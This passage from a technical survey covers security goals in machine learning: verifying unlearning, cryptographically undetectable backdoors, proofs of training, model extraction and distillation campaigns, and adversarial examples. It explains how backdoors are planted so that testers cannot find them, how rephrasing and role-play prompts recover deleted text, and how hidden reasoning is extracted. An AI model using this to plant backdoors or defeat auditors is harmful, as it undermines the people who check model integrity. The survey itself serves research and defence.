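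Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning "is only well-defined at the algorithmic level", as Dwork had argued for privacy. Their argument doesn't undermine the exact and approximate definitions, because those are statements about the algorithms A and U. But the hospital can't show from the weights that it met them. It can only claim to have run a particular deletion procedure, and somebody has to check that it did.

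A full training log is harder to forge than this suggests. An auditor can recompute each step, and an honest log differs from the recomputation only because computers round numbers slightly differently each time. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences. For the MNIST network with batches of 1,000, they were about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics chip and 10⁻⁷ on a different one, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out. Forging whole batches in networks trained at standard precision produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest difference. Forgery errors came close to honest differences mainly in low-precision training, when only one record in a batch of 100 had to be removed, and then only at some points in the run.

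Forging worked best for records on which the model already had a low loss, because these barely affect the update. It is therefore harder to forge a training history that omits an unusual record with a distinctive effect on the model.

This reply helps only an auditor who gets every intermediate version of the model and every training batch, which for a hospital contains patients' records. The auditor also has to choose a tolerance. Suliman and colleagues found differences of up to 10⁻⁶ between honest runs on two kinds of chip, so an auditor who allowed only the 10⁻⁸ seen on one chip would accuse an honest hospital. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes two ways for a dishonest provider to pass verification. One takes as much computation as honest retraining, and the other uses forging to avoid that computation.

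### Tests of forgetting in language models

Retraining a large language model after each deletion request is too expensive. Developers instead train the model a little further to make it forget certain text, so they have no retrained model to compare it with. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), testers therefore rely on substitute measures and benchmarks. One benchmark, TOFU, teaches a model facts about invented authors and then tests whether it can forget some of those facts. MUSE uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and WMDP contains questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.

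Models that pass such tests often still reveal the text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews work in which testers recovered it by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) adds role-playing instructions to these techniques. *REBEL* (2026) automated the search by evolving prompts to extract more text. Models treated with leading deletion methods leaked text in response to these prompts, and the standard measures substantially underestimated how much. Merely storing the weights with fewer digits can bring deleted text back.

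In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found faults in earlier benchmarks for forgetting in models that handle both images and text. These benchmarks had not checked whether forgetting extended beyond the examples used for deletion, had relied on invented facts added by fine-tuning, and had applied the same training settings to every method. When they corrected these faults, the deletion methods generalised much worse, and some earlier conclusions no longer held.

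Testers can also briefly fine-tune the model after the deletion. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which the deleted knowledge then resurfaced. If the fine-tuning data come from the deleted text itself, this is weak evidence that the model had retained the knowledge, since the same training would teach the text to a model that had never seen it. *BLUR* (2025) provides stronger evidence by reporting that a small amount of loosely related data can be enough to bring the knowledge back.

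These experiments mix two goals that share the name "unlearning". One is to remove the effect of particular training data. A model retrained without one news article meets the definition of exact unlearning, but it may still answer questions about the event because other newspapers covered it. Recovering the information therefore shows that deletion failed only if the same prompts and extra training recover less from a retrained model. Testers can make that comparison for TOFU's invented authors, but not for text scattered through pretraining data. The other goal, used for hazardous knowledge, is that nobody can get the information out of the model, wherever the model learned it. This is a property of the finished model, and a single successful prompt shows that the model lacks it.

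A competition at NeurIPS 2023 tried to apply the formal definition directly by fixing δ and estimating each entry's ε (*Are we making progress in unlearning?*, 2024). Estimating ε this way requires comparing many models after deletion with many retrained ones, which is infeasible for a large language model. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (January 2026) still listed guarantees of forgetting as an open problem.

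### A trigger that no query can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a trainer who is malicious from the start, rather than merely lazy. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

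Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, one that trains a model and outputs a secret key, and another that uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones, much as no efficient attacker can distinguish encryptions of two different messages. The test can be black-box, with only the ability to query the model, or white-box, with access to the weights and training data.

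Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any model without black-box testers being able to detect it. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally on them. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer signs the message and writes the signature into the low digits of the input.

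The proof is a reduction showing that anyone without the key who finds an input on which the altered and original models disagree has forged a signature. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), an assumption on which nearly all of cryptography depends. Seeing several triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. The trainer can also build the network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Someone reading the weights might notice the signature checker, though, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

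### A trigger hidden in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the second layer. Each unit in the first layer computes a cosine. An honest trainer draws the random weights from a normal distribution. The malicious trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but makes the dot product of each unit's weights with a secret vector almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and so flips the model's decision.

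Spotting the regularity means solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices. The quantum algorithm Anthropic published in November 2026 concerns structured lattices, a special case, so it doesn't give testers a way to find this backdoor. For another type of unit, Goldwasser and colleagues base the proof on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves finding a faint pattern confined to a few of many noisy measurements.

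The malicious trainer ran the prescribed learning algorithm on the prescribed data and changed only the random numbers. The bank could inspect the weights, the data and even the random numbers and still not know whether the model has this kind of backdoor, because the answer depends on how the trainer produced those numbers, and the finished model has no visible trace of that process. A practical weakness of the construction is that anyone who sees one input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract the two and obtain the key.

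In the lattice-based backdoor construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this weakness. So an undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily give its owner an advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove both properties for deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and inputs must be whole numbers. Adding their trigger key to an input instead changes the input a great deal but hardly changes the model's output. Someone with the key could make a system treat two very different inputs as alike. Without the key, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

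Hiding the key needs no computational assumption, because the honest and malicious distributions of weights are so close that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. When the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the distance between the distributions is about √(m/n), up to smaller factors. A ten-thousandfold compression therefore still leaves the tester an advantage of around 1 per cent. That is far too large for an encryption scheme, but a bank testing a single model would learn almost nothing from it.

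*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes the sparse PCA approach more practical by extending it to standard image classifiers with many layers. A method by Kalavasis and colleagues covers arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on a program-scrambling technique that is far too slow to use.

An outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data can't plant a cryptographic backdoor, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). The network has to learn the trigger from those examples, and a trigger that ordinary training can learn lacks the hardness of a cryptographic problem. The trainer can avoid this limit by setting the weights directly or choosing the random numbers.

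### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a defence that cleans a model whether or not it has a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir.

The idea comes from 1980s work on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, we can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls fails about 15 per cent of the time, so at most about 45 per cent of attempts go wrong. The majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly right, even though we don't know which inputs cause errors.

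Goldwasser and colleagues use a similar method for models that predict a number, when the true relationship is close to linear. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The user queries the model at both points, extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the value at the original input, repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates. A model that is accurate on most inputs can be backdoored on only a few, so the random points rarely land on those.

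The method can use an untrusted model because the user can check everything the method assumes about the model. A few labelled examples are enough to verify that the model is accurate on average. Security also depends on assuming that the true answers in the data follow a simple pattern and that the attacker can't change them. The guarantee therefore covers the data as well as the algorithm, which Papernot had suggested might be necessary.

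But the assumption is restrictive. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees, and they show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution. The linear method guarantees only that the error is at most 20n times the error the model may have on typical inputs, where n is the number of input numbers. With 100 input numbers, that is 2,000 times. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for photographs or text.

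An earlier proposal, from the 2022 paper, was to average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works only if the user knows roughly how far a trigger moves an input. An attacker who expects the noise can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that the average is corrupted too.

### Proofs of training

If the fault lies in the training procedure, the trainer could prove that it followed the right one. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds such proofs for models made of decision trees, states three requirements. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the model. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model except commitments, which are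 cryptographic values that fix both without showing them.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs by what they certify, and the choice decides which of the problems above they solve:

| What the proof certifies | Use against a false claim of deletion | Use against a planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of training on the sealed data | Shows that the model came from data without the record | Works only if it also covers the random numbers |
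| That each step clipped the gradients and added the stated noise | Supports an approximate guarantee with ε and δ | None |
| That the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor chose | None | None, since a backdoored model scores well too |

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) builds the kind of proof in the last row for language models. The computation these proofs require doesn't grow with the length of training, but they certify only what an ordinary test would measure, while keeping the weights secret.

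Proofs of private training would show that the developer added the noise, which can't be determined from the weights alone. The proof also has to show that the noise values came from a source the developer didn't control, because a developer who chose them could pick values that hide nothing. For backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

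For deletion, proving that every training step was computed correctly doesn't show where the data came from. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner could prove a correct calculation on a forged batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines this forgery as a game, which the attacker wins by finding a batch without the deleted records whose gradient is close to that of a batch with them. Its proofs of deletion are designed to resist such forgery. Near-copies remain a problem, because a proof that a hospital left out one file doesn't show that it left out a second file with the same facts in different words.

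Proofs of training also take a lot of computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that gradients, the optimiser's internal state and random sampling make them much larger than proofs of a single answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says the field is only beginning to build prototypes. Developers are starting with fine-tuning that changes a small add-on and keeps the rest of the model fixed. This does not remove a backdoor in the underlying model.

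Even a proof that took little computation would help only a customer who can say what the training procedure should have been. A company that only rents out computing power can prove that it ran the customer's program. But the bank in the loan example hired a company because it didn't know how to train a model, so it can't supply a program for such a proof.

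## Model theft: goals that protect the learned model

A rival lender could steal a bank's loan model by bribing an employee to copy the weights. It could also submit thousands of invented applications and train its own model on the decisions, which researchers call model extraction. A goal against theft protects the model's owner, who paid for the data, the computing and the search for a good design, whereas differential privacy and deletion rules protect the people whose records are in the training data. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the design search often costs more than the final training run.

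### What counts as a copy

No amount of querying can recover a network's exact weights. In the most common kind of network, a unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on if it is positive. If somebody doubles all the numbers on the way into a unit and halves those on the way out, the network gives the same answers as before. The answers therefore can't show which version the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues define extraction by what the copy does, and they order the attacker's possible goals from hardest to easiest:

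| Goal | The attacker succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | The copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input |
| Fidelity | The copy agrees with the original on most inputs from a stated distribution |
| Task accuracy | The copy gives the right answer at least as often as the original |

Suppose the bank's model decides 100 of 1,000 applications wrongly. A copy with perfect fidelity makes the same 100 mistakes. Another copy could be just as accurate but make 100 different mistakes, and so agree with the bank's model on only 800 applications. A rival lender could use either copy, but a fraudster looking for an application that the bank will wrongly approve needs the one that makes the same mistakes as the bank's model.

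High fidelity is hard to reach by training. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the original training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original on only 93.4 per cent of inputs. Training involves random choices, so even the owner would probably get a model with different mistakes if he retrained it. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this limit by calculating the weights directly from the model's answers, up to changes that don't affect the output. But their method worked only for two-layer networks and needed answers given to about 16 digits.

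### Why a useful service always gives something away

A useful prediction service cannot prevent people who query its model from building a better copy than people who haven't. An attacker who stores 10,000 answers can reproduce the model perfectly on those 10,000 inputs. This rules out a goal modeled on encryption, where a scheme is secure if its output gives the attacker practically no advantage. Dwork found the same obstacle in databases, where honest readers and attackers see the same figures.

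Attackers can copy some models completely. Suppose the bank calculates a score by multiplying each of 100 numbers in an application by a fixed weight and adding the results to a constant. The service returns the constant for an application full of zeros, and the constant plus one field's weight for an application with a 1 in that field and zeros elsewhere. An attacker can therefore learn the whole model with 101 queries.

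A model can be infeasible to copy exactly yet trivial to copy for every practical purpose. Jagielski and colleagues prove that exact copying can be this hard by constructing a network that returns zero on almost every input. With 30 units and inputs that take 256 values each, like the pixels of an ordinary image, the exceptions can make up as little as one input in 2⁸⁰. An attacker may need about 2⁸⁰ queries to find them, which would correspond to a security level of 80 bits against exact copying. But a program that always returns zero agrees with the network on all the other inputs, and anybody can write that program without sending a query.

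Functional equivalence is also a poor winning rule for a game. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has both sets of weights. NP-hard problems have no known efficient solution, so the referee might be unable to tell who won.

Owners therefore have to state their goals in terms of what an attack costs. Papernot takes the idea from the "work factor" in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles for secure computers, which advised comparing the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. For the bank, such a goal might be that nobody who spends less than a million dollars (an invented figure) on queries and computing ends up with a better model than the same money would buy without access to the service. The model they could get without access is the baseline,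 as blind guessing is in the encryption game.

This baseline changes because free models keep improving, and an attacker who starts from a good one needs fewer answers. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a copy's abilities depend partly on the number of answers the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. A cap on queries limits the number of answers but not the computing power.

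### The last layer of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI language models for less than $20 in queries.

The attack relies on a bottleneck in the design of language models. Just before choosing the next token, the model holds a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of at most 8,192.

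In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words, each answer is a list of five scores. Once the attacker has two different answers, every later answer is some multiple of one plus some multiple of the other. So the attacker can find the width by counting how many answers it takes before new ones stop adding information. Because computers round numbers, new answers in practice add almost nothing instead of exactly nothing, but the drop is sharp. For an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop appeared after slightly more than 2,048 answers.

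The attacker can also use the same answers to recover W·G, which is the layer itself with its columns mixed by an unknown h × h matrix G. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can determine G completely by querying a model of the usual design, because earlier layers could compensate for the mixing.

Commercial services did not return a score for every token. But they returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chances of chosen tokens, and together these features were enough to reconstruct the scores. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the results:

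| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google both changed their services before Carlini and colleagues published the attack. When the goal is to make theft expensive, a defence can help without preventing the attack. For example, if a service stops customers from combining the two features, the attack still works but becomes about ten times as expensive. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the scores, which makes the model less useful, or adding false columns to W so that the model looks wider than it is.

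The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 262 million of 65 billion (0.4 per cent) in the largest LLaMA model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers. They left open whether recovering weights directly threatens developers more than ordinary training on a model's answers does. Almost all the complaints that developers and governments made in 2026 were about training on answers.

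### Copying through answers in 2026

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers do it routinely with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
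|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

That comes to roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could reach. A limit of 10,000 queries per customer, like the one in the hospital's goal, would have stopped few of the accounts. Resellers ran them, in one case more than 20,000 at a time, and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. A query limit makes sense in a game with one attacker, but a company selling access over the internet doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person.

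In September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused three more companies, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that the six companies had taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but one of the models they list as a source is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

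*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. Moonshot had already denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. It also reported, in an article NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, that distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers both the American developers' complaints and the reply that they trained on other people's work without permission.

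The dispute is partly about what counts as theft. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as systematically using a model's answers or reasoning, without permission, to build or improve a different one. Jagielski's goals describe how good the copy is, while OpenAI's definition depends on permission, so the same queries and training can be an attack or a licensed service. It also covers any improvement, however small. This definition suits a contract, but a tester can't turn it into a game, because nothing in the copy shows whether its maker had permission.

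One of Anthropic's accusations fits none of Jagielski's three goals. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic reported that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days. Someone who forwards requests can imitate the model perfectly for as long as the access lasts, without training anything.

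### Protecting the reasoning

Much of the defence in 2026 concerned a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Developers show customers only a summary, because the full text is especially good training data. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

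These figures come close to a precise security goal because they specify what to protect, a class of attackers and a success rate. But the attackers are OpenAI's own, and a better attacker may appear. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2026, and that the providers then blocked the attacks.

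Even perfect secrecy for the reasoning would protect only part of the model's value, because hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse or more expensive but doesn't prevent copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning from the questions, answers and summaries that customers can see. Student models trained on this invented reasoning improved substantially, and did better than students trained on the answers and summaries alone. However, an OpenAI study found that students learn more about cybersecurity from the exact reasoning than from summaries.

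Anthropic measured its defences by the amount of data that copiers obtain. In October it estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had reduced this amount by around 90 to 99 per cent. The same reduction in MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would still leave between 130,000 and 1.3 million. By comparison, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used 10,750 examples, built from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, to further train an Alibaba model. An owner would want to know how much worse a copy gets when its maker has a tenth or a hundredth of the data, but that is much harder to measure.

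The defences have drawbacks. Anthropic wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. But it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect copying. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it.

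Copiers can also switch to another company's model. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that by December, Chinese developers were turning to Google's Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences. Some copiers buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model, as Tom's Hardware describes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Limits on accounts can't stop this, because the buyer never sends a query.

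### Watermarks as evidence of copying

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. To watermark a model, the owner trains it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs. If a competitor's model gives the same odd answers, it is probably a copy. The owner needs only black-box access to check.

The strength of this evidence is easy to calculate if the owner picks the odd answers at random, as with the newspaper's hidden number. With ten secret inputs and ten possible labels for each, an independent model has about a one in ten billion chance of matching all ten answers. The owner has to record the inputs and answers with a third party beforehand, or the competitor can object that the owner chose them after looking at the competitor's model.

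Papernot thinks that watermarks favour the thief. Owners plant a watermark with the same technique attackers use to plant a backdoor. A defender can keep changing the model after a backdoor is planted, but an owner must commit to a watermark before release, which gives the thief the last move. Papernot adds that removing such planted behaviour is often easier than inserting it robustly.

The cryptographic backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues would mark only a stolen model file, although nobody without the key can find the trigger and the backdoor can survive further training. If someone trains a new model on the original's answers to ordinary questions, the training data contain no valid signatures, so the new model can't learn the response. A watermark that does survive distillation could also end up in a model whose developer stole nothing, if the developer collected web pages on which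 other people had posted the marked answers.

Anthropic based its February accusations on other evidence. It matched internet addresses, payment methods and request details to particular companies, and in Moonshot's case to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence concerns how the copiers obtained the data and did not come from inspecting the finished models.

### Stealing the weight file

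Someone who steals the weights themselves gets an exact copy without any training. Goals against this kind of theft usually name a class of attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed five security levels:

| Level | Attackers whom the defences should probably stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
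| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

A security level in bits doesn't need separate categories of attacker. At 128 bits, neither a hobbyist nor an intelligence agency has enough computing power for the attack, and a security game defines what counts as a break. RAND's levels describe which attackers a company can probably stop, but they don't define a break with a game or specify how likely "probably" is. An assessor has to judge whether the company's locks, software and staff would withstand ten experts with a million dollars, and two assessors may disagree.

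Moving up a level is also harder than lengthening an encryption key. Encryption users can move from 128 to 256 bits with a little extra computing time, but a company moving from level 3 to level 4 has to change its buildings, its hardware and the way its employees work.

A thief can get a model's weights by bribing an engineer, without solving any hard mathematical problem. If the file is encrypted, the defender still has to protect the key and the machines that decrypt the weights to answer queries. More generally, Papernot points out that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. Researchers have also recovered a small network's weights by measuring the power consumption of the chip that ran it, which required neither the file nor unusual queries. Most work on extraction through queries, including that of Carlini and colleagues, assumes that the attacker can't learn anything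 from such side effects.

### Protecting the data, the model or both

A goal for the training data and a goal for the model can each hold without the other:

| What the owner does | Training data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights from ordinary training | Open to white-box attacks | Anybody has it |
| Publishes weights from private training, as with VaultGemma | Protected up to ε for each unit | Anybody has it |
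| Keeps weights from ordinary training secret | May leak through answers | Protected only as well as the file, and open to distillation |
| Keeps weights from private training secret | Protected up to ε, even after a theft | Protected only as well as the file, and open to distillation |

Without differential privacy, protecting the training data can depend on protecting the model. The hospital's goal allowed an attacker 10,000 queries to find out whether a patient's record was in the training data. An attacker could use those queries to build a copy of the model, then examine the copy's weights and query it as often as he likes. He would stay within the hospital's query limit but have white-box access to the copy. Jagielski and colleagues call this use of extraction "reconnaissance", as opposed to theft for profit.

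How much an attacker learns about individual patients from a copied model depends on the kind of copy. Membership attacks rely on unusual confidence on a particular record, so they need a copy with high fidelity. A functionally equivalent copy has the same confidence as the original on every patient. A copy trained for accuracy on public records may diagnose just as well but contain little trace of any individual, so the copy most valuable to a competitor can be nearly useless for exposing a patient.

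Differential privacy removes this dependence. Post-processing preserves the guarantee, so any copy made from the model's answers has a guarantee at least as strong as the original's. The owner has to keep the random noise from training secret, since anybody who knew it could subtract it, but the algorithm, the settings and the weights can all be public. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the noise in place of the key. Nothing comparable protects the model itself, because its value lies in the answers the owner sells.

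Protecting a model from theft can also make its privacy claims harder to check, because auditors need access to the training run or the weights, and an owner who fears theft has a reason to refuse it.

Copying a model through its answers can also protect private data. Papernot describes a method called PATE, in which the developer divides the private records into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote on every answer. One record can then change at most one vote, and a little noise in the count hides that vote. The developer uses the votes to label public examples, trains a new model on those labels and releases only the new model, which has never processed a private record. This is distillation, with the developer copying its own models to protect the people in the records. Each noisy vote uses up some of the privacy limit, so the developer has to ration its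 questions to the models.

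## Adversarial examples: a precise goal that misses many attacks

A thief who has copied a model can also use the copy to attack the original. He searches for inputs that the copy gets wrong and sends them to the original, which often makes the same mistakes. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of photographs that a leading image classifier had labelled correctly. People usually couldn't see the difference, but the classifier gave the altered photographs different labels. Resistance to such small changes became one of the few precisely stated integrity goals in machine learning.

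### What the goal requires

The most common test uses CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every one of them by up to 8. Papers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so the limit becomes 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the range. A classifier f meets the goal on a photograph x with the correct label y if

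f(x + δ) = y for every alteration δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255,

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of photographs on which it meets the goal.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that robust accuracy covers the worst alteration of each photograph but is still an average over photographs. A model with a robust accuracy of 70 per cent fails on the other 30 per cent, and an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one of those.

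A simple classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" otherwise. To change the output from "cat" to "dog", the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every number with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 0.96. If a photograph's total was 0.5, it is now negative, and the classifier outputs "dog".

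If the total is 1.2, no permitted alteration can change the answer. The calculation that shows this is a certificate of robustness, which is a proof, for one model and one input, that every alteration within the limit leaves the answer unchanged. For a network with many layers, a program can start from the permitted range of every pixel and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. If the lowest score in the chosen label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range, the answer is certified. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the program may fail to certify a photograph that no attacker could exploit. Determining exactly whether a permitted alteration can change the answer is NP-hard in general.

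A certificate doesn't establish that the label is right, and it doesn't cover new photographs. But anyone with the weights can check it, because robustness is a property of the trained model. Having the weights isn't enough to check a claim of private training or deletion.

### Where the benchmark stands

Each photograph has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted alterations, so testers can't try them all. They usually search with projected gradient descent, which finds the direction to move each pixel value to increase the model's loss, moves them all a small step, pulls any value more than 8 from the original back to that limit, and repeats. If the search finds nothing, a better one still might. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound.

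Many early defences looked strong only because the tester's search got stuck. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could count 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct under attack |
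|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Small network trained for certificates, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The highest-ranked model also learned from 300 million synthetic images. Even so, an attacker can make it mislabel about 20 of every 100 images it would otherwise get right.

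The small network has certificates for 3,224 of the 10,000 test photographs (32.24 per cent), and 3,264 survived the attack, so only 40 remain undecided. This is a much tighter result than most privacy audits achieve, but the network misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs.

Progress at the top of the ranking has stalled. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models in this category, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 leader first. Researchers still use the test, though, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) uses the same limit and attacks to evaluate a faster form of adversarial training.

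Standard attacks can also overestimate a defence's robustness. One 2024 model scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but a more suitable attack reduced this to 73.10 per cent. Bunzel still cites the higher figure. Bunzel also measures how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered photographs. The 98 models average 12 percentage points below the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5 per cent, and the ten most robust are about 6 points below it.

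### Attackers who don't keep their changes small

Gilmer and colleagues asked who would actually have to obey the limit. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

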